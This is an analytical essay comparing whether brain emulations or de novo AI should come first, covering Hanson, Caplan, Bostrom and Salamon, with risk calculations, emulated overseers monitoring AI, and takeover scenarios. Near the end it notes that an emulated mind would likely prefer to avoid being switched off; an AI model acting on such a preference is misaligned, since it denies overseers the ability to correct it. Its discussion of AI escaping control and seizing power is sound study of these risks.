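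Hanson also expects this economy to double every few weeks, compared with roughly every fifteen years today. A modern factory can produce machines equal in value to its own within about one to three months, but a skilled worker takes more than twenty years to raise and train. If factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, the whole economy could grow at roughly that pace. He gets a similar figure by assuming that the next era will speed up growth as much as farming and industry did. *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* argues that the case for radically faster growth holds up fairly well even if one rejects the book's sociology, because it requires only that capital can turn almost directly into labour.

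The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), calls the forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, scarce resources and jobs that still need slow humans to limit growth, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. The historical comparison is weak because it extrapolates from only two earlier changes. The argument about factories is better, but it shows only how quickly machines could multiply if nothing else were scarce. Wages would still be very low if the economy grew more slowly, but people would have more time to notice what was happening and change the rules.

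### A world to manage or a loss of control

Hanson thinks people should prepare for this world and try to improve it. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, he says he first asks what is likely if no one makes a special effort to avoid it, and he warns against overestimating our ability to change the course of the future. In 1994 he argued that a ban would merely move the work to another country. Any delay from a ban would also add to the hardware overhang, making the eventual transition more sudden and giving the first uploads a bigger advantage over later ones.

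Hanson also expects most humans to do well. They could no longer earn wages, but they would start out owning everything, and their investments would grow with the economy. If the economy doubled monthly, $1,000 that kept pace would become about $4 million in a year. People with no investments would gain nothing from this growth, so he advises everyone to diversify their assets early and prefers taxing uploads to forbidding them.

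Emulations could try to seize human property, but he thinks they would hesitate if they shared laws, banks and friendships with humans. He notes that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, partly because blond people might be targeted next. He opposes segregating emulations or treating them as property because he thinks this would make a revolt more likely.

Caplan objects that this peace would be fragile under Hanson's own assumptions. Emulations would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he puts the chance at around 40% a year. That figure implies about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be only forty, which lowers the chance to about 18%. Even at that rate, humans would be unlikely to keep their property for long. Caplan doesn't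 expect a revolt, because he thinks owners would copy only docile people.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander is more worried about what would happen to the emulations. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he points out that ordinary drugs already suppress sexual desire and sharpen concentration. An employer could apply such effects to particular regions of an emulated brain. The emulation would have no body to suffer side effects, and there would be a backup in case of mistakes. The employer might also control the reward centres of its workers' brains. Alexander fears an economy in which companies sell to other companies and no one wants anything except the next task.

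In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that many of the traits Alexander expects employers to remove are useful. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form and keep relationships. He adds that Alexander, who holds a demanding job and also writes long essays, is the sort of person an emulation economy would copy. This is a good answer for the first emulations, because their makers would not know how to remove much without breaking something. But Hanson says he offers no assurances about the long term, which is mostly what existential risk concerns.

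### Breeding cleverer emulations

Owners could also use copying to produce emulations more intelligent than any human. They could, for example, make ten thousand copies of a scientist, alter each at random, test them on hard problems, and keep the few that did best. Repeating this with the winners would be an evolutionary algorithm, which requires no theory of how brains produce intelligence. If the winners were also better at running the procedure, they might start an intelligence explosion without any de novo AI.

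However, nobody would know what else had changed. If an altered copy solved 8% more problems than the original, she might be reasoning better, or she might have stopped feeling lonely or lost interest in everything except pleasing her examiners. Her score would be the same in each case, and every later copy would inherit the change. If each round carried a 5% chance of an unnoticed shift in values, the chance of at least one shift in twenty rounds would be 64%.

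The operators could reduce this danger by taking long pauses between rounds, so that the improved emulations could work out what the last changes had done and design safer ones. They could also stop after modest gains and have the smarter emulations work on other problems, such as making AI safe. But these precautions only help if everyone who can run the procedure takes them, which is an argument for strict regulation or a monopoly. The people involved might also not be cautious by nature. Destructive scans will attract volunteers who tolerate risk, and the procedure creates so many damaged minds that only people willing to accept this will carry it out.

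Hanson expects much smaller changes. He thinks the brain's complexity will limit what anyone can usefully alter. Emulations might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but he thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. The brain is resilient to injury, but a large change is much harder to benefit from than to survive. Testing would also be slow, because it may take months of subjective time to find out whether an altered scientist does better research. The method seems plausible for small improvements and uncertain for large ones. Even so, a small improvement that came with a change in values could spread widely if it made emulations cheaper or more productive.

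### How strong the selection would be

A modest advantage in growth can quickly matter. Suppose two groups of emulations start at equal size. One takes no leisure and grows by 10% a month, while the other takes evenings off and grows by 5%. After five years (60 months), the first group has grown by a factor of 1.10^60, or about 304, and the second by a factor of 1.05^60, or about 18.7. The first group then makes up about 94% of the combined population.

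The leisured group has grown to nearly nineteen times its original size, and its members may be perfectly content, though they would have little influence if votes or wealth followed numbers. If hardware were fixed and the two groups kept the same ratio between their growth factors, they would have the same shares as in the growing population, but the leisured group would have lost 88% of its members. If the faster group instead began as one emulation in a thousand, it would have less than 2% of the population after five years and would need more than twelve years to reach half.

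Laws could weaken this selection without stopping it. If a tax on copying reduced the faster group's growth from 10% to 6% a month, its share after five years would be 64%. The tax would have to apply nearly everywhere, or the faster group would move. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias, that stopping selection entirely would require a strong government over all of civilisation, and that such a civilisation might slowly rot. He also thinks the surveillance needed to control copying would be hard to manage. Shulman's joint inspectors might make it manageable, but would give the government that ran them a frightening amount of power.

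Competition would also depend on who owns the hardware. In Shulman's scenario, emulations compete for the computers they run on. If humans owned all the computers, an emulation could multiply only when a human chose to pay for it. Caplan expects those humans to choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint. The owners would still compete with each other, and one who gave her emulations free evenings would earn less, but a rich owner with no debts could afford to. A docile workforce would be unlikely to seize power for itself, but it would obey an owner who wanted to seize power.

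The choice of whom to scan could weaken selection further, because selection requires variation. A computer can copy an emulation exactly, without the mutations that occur in genes. If owners ran emulations of only a dozen carefully chosen people, left them unaltered, and regularly returned copies to their saved states, competition could change how common each of the dozen was but could hardly produce a new kind of mind. This would last only until someone scanned another person who was willing to work for less. Hanson expected in 1994 that investors would look for people willing to accept the lowest wages, and that the values of these few early uploads would soon dominate.

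Groups with humane values might also copy their rivals' strategy. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) makes this argument about settling space, where one group wants to create worthwhile lives and another wants only to expand. The humane group can also expand at nearly the maximum speed, so it should be almost as competitive. Similarly, the emulations who like free evenings could give them up for five years, grow at 10% a month, and take their leisure afterwards. This would work if growing quickly required only patience, but not if it required altering their minds so that they no longer wanted free evenings, because they would then have no reason to take them afterwards.

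## The argument that two intelligence explosions carry more risk than one

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raises an important objection to developing emulations before AI, based on the limits of the human brain. An emulation copies the brain's design and its limits, and running it faster or choosing carefully whom to copy doesn't change that design. Better designs for a mind presumably exist, so de novo AI would probably still follow. Humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, whereas it might have to survive only one if AI came first.

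### Why AI would follow emulations

A machine mind can outdo people by thinking faster, working in larger numbers or thinking better. Unaltered emulations would have only the first two advantages. A million copies of a physicist could try a million approaches to a problem in an afternoon, but none of them could follow an argument too complicated for the original physicist. Bostrom suggests that an AI could use all the available computing power for one mind more easily than an emulation could, and that this mind might think better than any human.

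AI would probably also be cheaper than emulations. An emulation has to reproduce the activity of neurons, including any roundabout processes the brain happened to evolve, while an AI's designer can use any method that works. In an economy where emulations earn little more than the rent on their computers, an AI that did the same work on a tenth of the hardware would put them out of business.

Emulated researchers might also speed up the arrival of AI. Suppose AI is still thirty years of human research away when the first emulations start work. Emulations that think a hundred times faster than people could do thirty years' thinking in under four months, though experiments and chip-making would slow them down. The transition to AI might therefore begin before society had adjusted to emulations.

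Bostrom calls this kind of link a technology coupling, meaning that developing one technology reliably leads to another, either as a necessary step on the way or as an obvious next step. He also conjectures, more generally, that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

Emulations might want to stop AI from being developed, since it would take their jobs and could kill them along with everyone else. A world government staffed by emulations might well try to ban AI research, perhaps using the joint inspection teams that Shulman proposed. But Bostrom points out that digital minds could design a new generation of AI without leaving much physical trace. To enforce a ban, the government would have to monitor emulations' work nearly everywhere for as long as the ban lasted, so emulations could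 probably delay AI more easily than prevent it.

There might also be no clear point at which the second transition begins. Owners who bred cleverer emulations would gradually move away from the human design. After enough rounds of breeding, the emulations might have as little in common with a person as a de novo AI does, and they would then pose much of the same danger.

### Why AI-first counts as one transition

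Emulation would probably still become possible after AI, but Bostrom argues that the order of arrival affects the total risk. He gives the example of molecular nanotechnology, which might also arrive before or after superintelligence. A well-built superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people and might be able to prevent wars and technology races, so it would reduce the danger from nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would not reduce the danger from superintelligence, so a world that develops nanotechnology first faces both sets of risks instead of one.

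If emulation arrived after AI, a controlled superintelligence could manage it, for example by securing the computers that hold emulations and enforcing limits on copying.

AI would also leave emulations with little to do. Bostrom thinks mature AI would make them obsolete except as a way of preserving individual people. An emulated engineer is valuable to her employer because nothing else can do her job as cheaply. If AI were already doing better engineering for less when a company scanned her, her copies would give nobody an economic or military lead. Rivals would then have no reason to race, even if no superintelligence were managing anything. And if the AI transition killed everyone, emulations would add no later risk.

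The assumption that a superintelligence would manage later dangers is less secure. Somebody would have to solve the problem of controlling AI and then use the controlled AI for this purpose. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, including lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks this danger exists even if no AI escapes control. An AI that obeyed a hundred owners might help one of them design a plague. States with obedient AIs might also cooperate no better than states do now. Bostrom himself allows for later surges, caused by a breakthrough to a higher level of superintelligence or by nanotechnology, and these could follow an AI-first transition too.

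So the AI-first order probably has more than one dangerous period. This weakens Bostrom's argument less than one might expect, because both orders end with AI in the world. If obedient superintelligence is equally dangerous in both, that danger cancels out in the comparison. The argument requires only that emulations be much less dangerous after AI than before it, and their loss of economic value is a good reason to think they would be.

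### The arithmetic

Let a be the probability of an existential catastrophe in the AI transition if there are no emulations beforehand. For the other order, let e be the risk of the emulation transition, i the risk in the interval between the two transitions, and b the risk of the AI transition once emulations exist. Both i and b are risks to a world that has survived up to that point. Humanity has to get through all three periods, so the total risk of the emulation-first order is

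1 − (1 − e)(1 − i)(1 − b).

Bostrom describes the total risk as the sum of the risks of the two transitions, which is a good approximation when both are small. When they are large, the total has to be worked out by multiplying the chances of surviving each transition. If each risk is 50%, for example, the chance of surviving both is 25%, so the total risk is 75%.

The interval between the two explosions needs its own term because some risks grow with time. Bostrom distinguishes step risks, which come from a particular transition and end with it, from state risks, which build up for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. The risk of nuclear war between rival states is a state risk. A danger of 0.2% a year comes to about 2% over ten years and 18% over a century, so a long ban on AI would also carry risk. In a world of emulations, some state risks might also build up more in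 each calendar year. Emulated politicians and generals who thought a hundred times faster than people could have a century's worth of disputes in a year.

The two orders are equally dangerous when the emulation-first total equals a, which happens when

b = 1 − (1 − a) / ((1 − e)(1 − i)).

Emulation-first is safer only if b is below this break-even value. If, for illustration, e is 10% and i is 2%, humanity's chance of reaching the AI transition is 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2%. If a is 20%, b has to fall to 9.3%, so having emulations would have to remove more than half the risk from AI. If a is 60%, b has to fall only to 54.6%. If a is 5%, no value of b is low enough, because the first two periods already carry a risk of 11.8%.

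The break-even value also depends heavily on e. With i still at 2%, three illustrative levels of emulation risk give these values of b:

| AI risk without emulations (a) | e = 2% | e = 10% | e = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | none | none |
| 20% | 16.7% | 9.3% | none |
| 40% | 37.5% | 32.0% | 18.4% |
| 60% | 58.4% | 54.6% | 45.6% |
| 80% | 79.2% | 77.3% | 72.8% |

The middle column shows why pessimists about AI tend to favour emulations first. To compensate for an 11.8% chance of never reaching the AI transition, the chance of surviving it has to rise by about 13% in relative terms. Someone who puts that chance at 40% needs emulations to raise it to about 45%. Someone who starts at 80% needs nearly 91%, and someone who starts at 95% would need more than 100%. Pessimists give up less by risking an emulation transition first, because they think humanity probably wouldn't survive the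 AI transition anyway.

People can therefore agree about everything to do with emulations and still prefer opposite orders, because they disagree about how risky AI would be on its own. Suppose two people believe that emulations would halve the risk from AI, and accept the figures of 10% for e and 2% for i. If one thinks AI alone carries a 10% risk, building emulations first raises her total to 16.2%. If the other thinks AI alone carries a 60% risk, building emulations first lowers his total to 38.3%.

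If emulations that arrive after AI also carry a small risk, the comparison becomes slightly more favorable to emulation-first. Suppose a is 20% and the later emulations carry a further risk of 5%. The AI-first total is then 24%, and the break-even value of b rises from 9.3% to 13.8%. Emulations would still have to reduce the risk from AI by nearly a third to break even.

### What a race does to the figures

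A race to build emulations would raise e, because hurried projects would use untested emulations on insecure computers. If e rises from 10% to 25%, someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% has no reason to want emulations first, however helpful those emulations might later be. Someone who puts it at 60% can still want them first, but b must be below 45.6% instead of 54.6%.

A race might raise b as well. Powers that had raced to build emulations would enter the AI transition as enemies, and Bostrom gives a reason to think their second contest could be more decisive than the first. Suppose two projects complete the emulation transition a few days apart, and the transition is slow enough that neither dominates the other. Research might then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research does. The leading project could develop the next technology within those few days, before its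 rival had time to catch up.

This effect would disappear if spying and other ways of spreading technology sped up as much as research did. Bostrom also notes that the important measure is the second transition's steepness, meaning how quickly it unfolds compared with everything else happening at the time. If everything had become faster, the second transition would be less steep.

If one side gained a decisive lead, it might be more willing to use it than human governments have been. Superhuman minds would advise its leaders on what they could achieve, and leaders who were emulations could keep backups of themselves in case of retaliation. Bostrom therefore thinks a second transition could allow one power to take control of the world. That power might prevent later wars, or it might impose a permanent tyranny, which would count as an existential catastrophe. A race makes the prospect of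 tyranny more worrying because it favours whoever was quickest.

### Whether two transitions are really worse than one

Two small transitions may be safer than one large one, so the number of transitions does not by itself determine the risk. Emulations might divide the jump from human minds to superintelligence into two parts, and the total risk would then depend on how risk varies with the size of a jump. Suppose the whole jump carries a 40% risk. If halving the jump halves the risk, each half carries a 20% risk and the total is 36%. If risk grows with the square of the jump, each half carries a 10% risk and the total is 19%. If risk doesn't depend on the size of the jump, each half carries a 40% risk and the total is 64%.

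Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Bostrom doubts that emulations would bring humanity much closer to mature AI, because the gap between the two could still be wide. If so, the first step would be small and the second nearly as large as it would be without emulations, and most of the benefit would have to come from what the emulations did between the two steps.

Success in the first transition could also be evidence about the second. A world with careful governments and secure computers is more likely to survive both transitions than a reckless one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless. The emulation transition carries a 2% risk in a careful world and an 18% risk in a reckless one, and the later AI transition carries risks of 5% and 35%. The average risks are then 10% for emulation and 20% for AI. Treating them as independent, and ignoring the interval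 between the transitions, gives a total risk of 28%.

However, a world that has already survived emulation is slightly more likely to be careful. Its risk from AI is about 18.7% instead of 20%, and the true total is 26.8%. The formula still works if b is the risk to a world that has survived emulation, which is how Bostrom defines the second risk. An estimate of b based on today's uncertainty about the world, without adjusting for that survival, would be too high here.

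If the correlation were much stronger, every world that failed at emulation might have failed at AI anyway. The first transition would then bring some catastrophes forward without adding to the total. This seems unlikely, because the two transitions would require partly different abilities, and a civilisation could be quite good at handling emulation but still fail at AI. To survive emulation, people would mostly need to keep files secure, regulate copying and avoid war. Bostrom thinks that controlling an AI requires foresight and theoretical insight, and that historical experience would help less with it.

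If the world survived the emulation transition, the population that went on to build AI might be less cautious than humans are now, because competition among emulations could have favoured those who never stopped working and asked few questions. In that case b could be higher than a, and building emulations first would be more dangerous even if the emulation transition itself carried no risk.

Another objection is that the first emulations may be too slow and expensive to cause an explosion, in which case e might be only 1%. But such emulations would also do little to make AI safer. If a is 20%, i is 2% and b is 19%, the total risk is 21.4%, slightly higher than the 20% without emulations. The speed and numbers that make emulations dangerous would also let them help with AI, so a low e probably comes with a b close to a.

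The emulation transition could also be abrupt. Bostrom sees no clear reason why emulation should produce a slower takeoff than AI, though he thinks emulations might use hardware less efficiently. *Superintelligence 27* goes slightly further, suggesting an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. A hardware overhang could make progress abrupt.

The size of i is also disputed. Bostrom thinks existential state risk is low at present, and that a catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely if technology stayed as it is. *Superintelligence 27* reports an objection that Kenzi Amodei made in a discussion of computer hardware. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading through space, so at least one step between a lifeless star and such a civilisation, known as the "Great Filter", must be extremely hard to get past. If that step lies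 ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that took over the universe would be visible too. Other dangers, perhaps ones that nobody has thought of, would then deserve a larger share of the concern.

On this view, i should be higher and a should be lower, and both changes count against developing emulations first. But the hard step may be in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising space. The absence of visible aliens is therefore weak evidence about a particular interval in human history.

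### Bostrom's verdict

Bostrom thinks that having emulations first would probably make the AI transition safer, which means b is probably lower than a. When he adds the risk of the emulation transition, he finds it very unclear which order has the lower total risk, so he does not know whether b is below the break-even value. *Superintelligence 27* says the reduction in risk applies to the first transition, but in the order Bostrom is discussing, the AI transition comes second.

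Bostrom thinks the emulation-first order should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage an AI transition, even after allowing for improvements before AI arrives. He expects the danger to decline over several decades as researchers make progress on controlling AI and perhaps as people become better at cooperating. Someone might think that AI would carry a 60% risk today but only 30% if it arrived forty years from now. With e at 10% and i at 2%, the break-even value of b for the 30% risk is 20.6%. Emulations would then have to remove about a third of the danger, compared with about a tenth if AI arrived today.

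Someone can also prefer that emulations come first without wanting to speed up emulation research. If emulations were going to arrive first anyway, Bostrom says, hurrying them would be counterproductive because it would leave less time to prepare. If AI were far ahead, extra emulation research would be unlikely to change the order. He therefore thinks promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who expects the two to arrive at about the same time.

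Such a person should also be very pessimistic about humans learning to control AI, and not too worried about a second transition, a multipolar outcome or the possibility that the research would produce neuromorphic AI instead. They should also want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so faster research would matter mainly if machine intelligence in general took a long time. Faster research might therefore suit someone who wanted superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but feared getting it before anyone could control it. Bostrom thought the dates were too uncertain to give this consideration much weight.

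All these conditions assume what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which gives future people the same weight as people alive now. He thinks faster progress towards emulation is desirable if we consider only the interests of existing people and those who will exist whatever we do. This is because nearly everyone now alive will otherwise die within a century, and a successful intelligence explosion might save them. *Superintelligence 27* adds that people who hold this view should become more cautious once they have a reasonable chance of living much longer, because they would then lose more in a catastrophe.

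On the second-transition argument, 80,000 Hours says only that total risk could be higher if emulation came first. It adapted its list of considerations from Bostrom's chapter, so its agreement with him is not independent evidence. It is unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good overall, but says that better answers could be extremely valuable and that it knows of nobody working on the problem full time.

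One of 80,000 Hours' conditions for favouring the research is that it makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. A small calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a is 60%, b is 40%, e is 10% and i is 2%. Total existential risk is then 60% if AI comes first and about 47% if emulation does. A research programme that raised the chance of emulation coming first from zero to 5% would reduce the risk by about 0.65 percentage points. But if the programme also increased the danger from AI by one percentage point in the 95% of cases where AI still came first, it would raise existential risk overall.

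## The case that emulations would make the later arrival of AI safer

Emulations are worth having first only if they reduce the risk from AI by more than their own arrival adds. Many of those who argued early on that they would worked at or around the Singularity Institute. One of them, Anna Salamon, made the case in some detail in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least roughly human ability across most intellectual work.

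Salamon thinks the present situation can't last and will end in permanent totalitarianism, a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion, or human extinction. Like Bostrom, she thinks a world of emulations would also be unstable, because emulated researchers would go on to build AGI unless research stopped for good. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) makes the same inference. Salamon therefore treats emulation as a stage on the way to AI, and she thinks passing through it probably makes a good ending more likely.

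In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) gives three reasons why emulations could make the later arrival of AI safer. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so society could use that knowledge to choose whom to scan and to design institutions for emulations before any exist. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor the less humanlike AIs that came later. Emulated researchers would also do a great deal of thinking for each unit of computing power, so they would be more likely to build AI that they understood.

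The last reason is that computers would seem slow to fast emulations. If an experiment took a day, emulations running at 100 times human speed would feel they had waited more than three months, so they would often find it quicker to work out why a design behaves as it does than to try a thousand variants. Human researchers have the opposite incentive, because hardware keeps getting cheaper while they think at the same speed. In her talk, Salamon repeats a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so they would be better able to keep up with their own AI experiments. But a company run by ordinary humans could still use brute force.

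Salamon also reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer entry to AGI. She gives no numbers, and the participants were not a random sample of experts. Their answer also leaves out the risk of the emulation transition itself, which is half of the problem.

### Testing people and starting them again

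Salamon would use the repeated testing that Shulman describes on the emulations that develop later technology. Once operators knew how an emulation reacted to boredom, flattery or a bribe, they could give it one narrow job, such as checking part of an AI's design, and restart it before the work changed it. An organisation of such emulations might be more predictable than any of its members would be outside it.

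Salamon illustrated the idea with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and called it a dystopian vision. She said moral objections might prevent anyone from doing this. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that suggests what those objections might be. In 2080, after AI catastrophes in the 2030s and a pause on AI, a laboratory turns to emulation. It expects to correct cognitive faults by trial and error, adjusting the connectome and other settings, while it runs extensive safety tests in a high-security building. If the emulation is a person, each adjustment is something like experimental brain surgery and the building is a prison. The moral case against a project is therefore likely to be stronger if it controls its emulations more thoroughly.

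Salamon thinks emulations would have some advantages even without these methods. They could live indefinitely, so they might take a longer view and avoid unnecessary risks. They would also have lived through one radical change in technology and might take the next one more seriously. These arguments are plausible but fairly speculative. Emulations with backups might equally become careless, because if a mistake killed one copy, they would lose only the memories formed since the last save.

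### Familiar minds

Bostrom considers three possible advantages of emulations over AI: people understand human behaviour better, emulations would inherit human motives, and the takeoff might be slower. He has doubts about all three. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that emulations only need to be safer than the alternatives. An emulation of a person with ordinary failings could be dangerous and still be preferable to an AI whose aims nobody knows. Even *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that emulations themselves would probably be worth the risk, given the danger from AGI.

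People have long experience judging whom to trust and writing rules for those they don't trust, and they could use much of it before the first brain is scanned. A project could choose its candidates years in advance, and lawyers could draft rules under which even selfish emulations would gain by behaving well. For example, a company could pay emulated auditors for each error they found in one another's work. It is harder to prepare this way for an AI whose design nobody has thought of yet.

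*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends candidates for uploading who are of a suitable age, have no brain injury or mental disorder, know AI research well and understand its dangers. It also argues for uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one of them behaves badly.

Some supporters have suggested uploading much larger groups. They compare a world that uploads 1,000 engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people with a world whose best scientists build an AI they believe is safe. If a few of the uploads turned out to be sociopaths, the others could stop them, but there might be nobody able to stop the AI if the scientists were wrong about it.

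Suppose that, even after careful screening, each candidate has a 1% chance of abusing great power. A project that uploads one person then runs a 1% risk of creating an unopposed tyrant. A project that uploads 1,000 people would include about ten dangerous people and 990 others who could oppose them. This is probably much safer, as long as the ten can't get enough computers to make thousands of copies of themselves. However, a larger group gives little protection against a fault in the emulation software, because the fault would affect everyone in the group.

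Experience with people is less useful for understanding altered emulations, whose motives may have changed without anyone noticing. Even an unaltered emulation would face circumstances that psychologists have never studied. It might run at a hundred times human speed, work beside copies of itself, and know that its employer could delete it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that an emulation might be less moral than the original person because its environment and abilities would be so different.

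Bostrom adds that designers can build an AI to be easy to understand. The brain was not designed that way, and Salamon compares it to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that a change in one place has effects everywhere. This tangle might help at first by making it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, but it would also make the effects of any improvement hard to check.

### Human motives

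An AI might have no interest in keeping humans alive, whereas an emulated person would presumably still care about her children and friends. Eth, who had earlier helped forecast a fairly benign outcome for emulation, suggested in 2017 that emulation was probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if the people scanned were unusually moral. *AGI Safety Literature Review* leaves open whether researchers will ever have mathematical guarantees that justify more confidence in AI than people could have in an emulation.

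The first difficulty is that an emulation might work well without inheriting all of these motives. An employer can easily tell whether an emulated engineer still designs good bridges, but it is harder to tell whether she still cares as much about the people who will cross them. If her compassion depends on details of brain chemistry that the scan missed, she could pass every professional test without it. Bostrom therefore suspects that copying motives may require higher fidelity than producing a useful worker does.

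A faithful copy might not be reassuring either, because people are often cruel and those with power often abuse it. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 27*, one participant suggested learning from intelligent animals that don't hunt or make war, such as elephants, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

Human motives probably also change which kinds of failure are likely. If an AI's makers fail to give it the right aims, it may kill everyone because people are in the way. An emulation that slowly lost some of its values while improving itself might leave a world much worse than it could have been, but one where people still lived decent lives. That is a considerable advantage for someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction. But humans are capable of malice, and a malicious emulation might keep people alive to hurt or dominate them, which an indifferent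 AI would have no reason to do.

### A slower takeoff

Bostrom isn't convinced that emulations would take over work more slowly than AI would, but if they did, people would have more time to notice faults, secure computers and regulate copying.

A slow takeoff also gives rivals time to catch up. Suppose the leading projects are six months apart. If the leader goes from its first working emulation to dominance in two weeks, it finishes long before the second project has a working emulation. If the leader takes two years, the second, third and fourth projects all have one before it finishes. The result is more likely to be multipolar, which Bostrom thinks is bad.

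Several powers with emulations would probably race to build AI, and take fewer precautions as a result. So a slow emulation transition could be safer in itself and still make the AI transition more dangerous. The powers might use the extra time to reach an agreement, perhaps with joint inspection teams like those Shulman proposed. If they didn't, they might have been better off with a single cautious leader, though people outside that leader's country would have to trust the leader a great deal.

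### Why the second transition might be milder

*Superintelligence 27* also gives Bostrom's reasons for thinking that emulations could make the AI transition less explosive. The first is that new AIs would no longer be so much faster and more numerous than everyone else. Suppose an AI takes a week to go from roughly human ability to being able to escape control. Human overseers would have seven days to notice and respond, but emulated overseers running at a hundred times human speed would experience that week as 700 days, giving them almost two years to study the AI's behaviour and decide what to do.

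The AI might be faster still. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a human, it would be a hundred times as fast as these overseers, who would be in the same position as humans facing an AI that ran at a hundred times human speed. Bostrom's point is strongest if emulations can use most of the available hardware and the first AIs are not much more efficient than emulations.

Control is probably also easier when the overseer and the AI are closer in intelligence. An auditor who can nearly follow a proof is more likely to find a mistake in it than one who understands none of it. But unaltered emulations would be no better at difficult ideas than the people they were copied from. Emulations altered to be more intelligent could narrow the gap, though people would understand their motives least. A reasonable compromise might be to use moderately improved emulations and have unaltered ones watch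 them.

The last reason is that the first project to build emulations might be able to extend its lead. It could then develop AI without much interference from others, and spend longer making it safe.

### How much a lead would be worth

Salamon uses the example of the United States, which was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a country with a similar lead had emulations that ran at 1,000 times human speed, she says, they would have 4,000 years in which to design safety measures. In general, the thinking time is the lead multiplied by the speed:

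| Speed compared with humans | One-year lead | Four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 years | 20 years |
| 100 times | 100 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 years | 4,000 years |

How fast emulations could run is disputed, and some estimates for current hardware are close to five times human speed. Five extra years would help, but a well-funded human project might gain as much by hiring more people. A thousand years would be long enough to found several new sciences. Much of the case for a safer second transition therefore depends on how fast emulations would actually run, which Salamon leaves open. She says only that these speeds are possible if there is a lot of spare hardware.

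Fast thinking would also speed up AI development. Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds everything up equally, and notes that it would change only when things happen. Emulations would make AI safer only if they sped up safety research more than they sped up other AI research, or if the leader deliberately held back that other research.

Suppose that building AI takes 20 years of thinking and 10 years of experiments and chip-making, while making it safe takes 60 years of thinking and 2 years of experiments. Emulations can speed up the thinking but not the experiments or chip-making. At human speed, AI arrives after 30 years and the safety work is ready after 62, which is 32 years too late. With emulations running at five times human speed, AI and the safety work each take 14 years. At a hundred times human speed, AI takes 10.2 years and the safety work takes 2.6, so the safety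 work is ready more than seven years before AI arrives.

But if the safety work also needs ten years of experiments, it never catches up. Even at a hundred times human speed, it would take 10.6 years, about five months longer than building AI. Emulations therefore help most if making AI safe is mainly a theoretical problem. Salamon and Bostrom both expected theory to matter a great deal. If safety researchers mostly learn by building AI systems and watching them fail, a leader with emulations would still have to wait for those systems, and might have to slow other work to give the researchers enough time.

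No human has worked for 1,000 years, and an emulation who did might end up with very different values. Her employer could keep her values stable by restarting her from the original file, but she would then forget her research. She could leave notes for the next copy. If each copy worked for ten years, 1,000 years of research would take a hundred copies, and each new copy would have to spend part of her time reading what the others had written. Human science already works roughly like this, with each generation learning from the previous one, so the method might be good enough, though it would certainly produce less than one person with a perfect memory working continuously for 1,000 years.

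A lead gives a project time to be careful, but it is also a large part of what rivals want. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead, which supports Salamon's argument. But a government that expected its rival to do 1,000 years of research in the coming year would be desperate to prevent it. If the rival's emulations ran at only five times human speed, the government would have much less to fear, and the leader would have much less time for precautions.

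Even a brief lead could be valuable at the higher speed. If spies stole the files after a month, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have had the equivalent of about 83 years to think. A leader that had used that time to design a safe AI could perhaps share the design with everyone, including the thieves. But the leader might also have used it to design weapons, and its rivals couldn't easily tell which it had done. Salamon's argument therefore works best for a project that is well ahead, has very secure computers and can convince other powers that it isn't a threat. Few projects in a race would meet all three conditions.

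### Russell's objection

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine if they could see its behaviour but not its workings. He says this applies to "souped-up" copies of human brains and to programs that researchers produce by simulating evolution, because these methods guarantee that nobody will understand how the result works. He calls both proposals "so obviously a bad idea" that he won't discuss them further.

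Russell himself proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which are uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because it would take their wish to switch it off as evidence that it was making a mistake. An emulated person would have her own preferences, probably including a strong preference for staying switched on, which Russell wants machines to lack.

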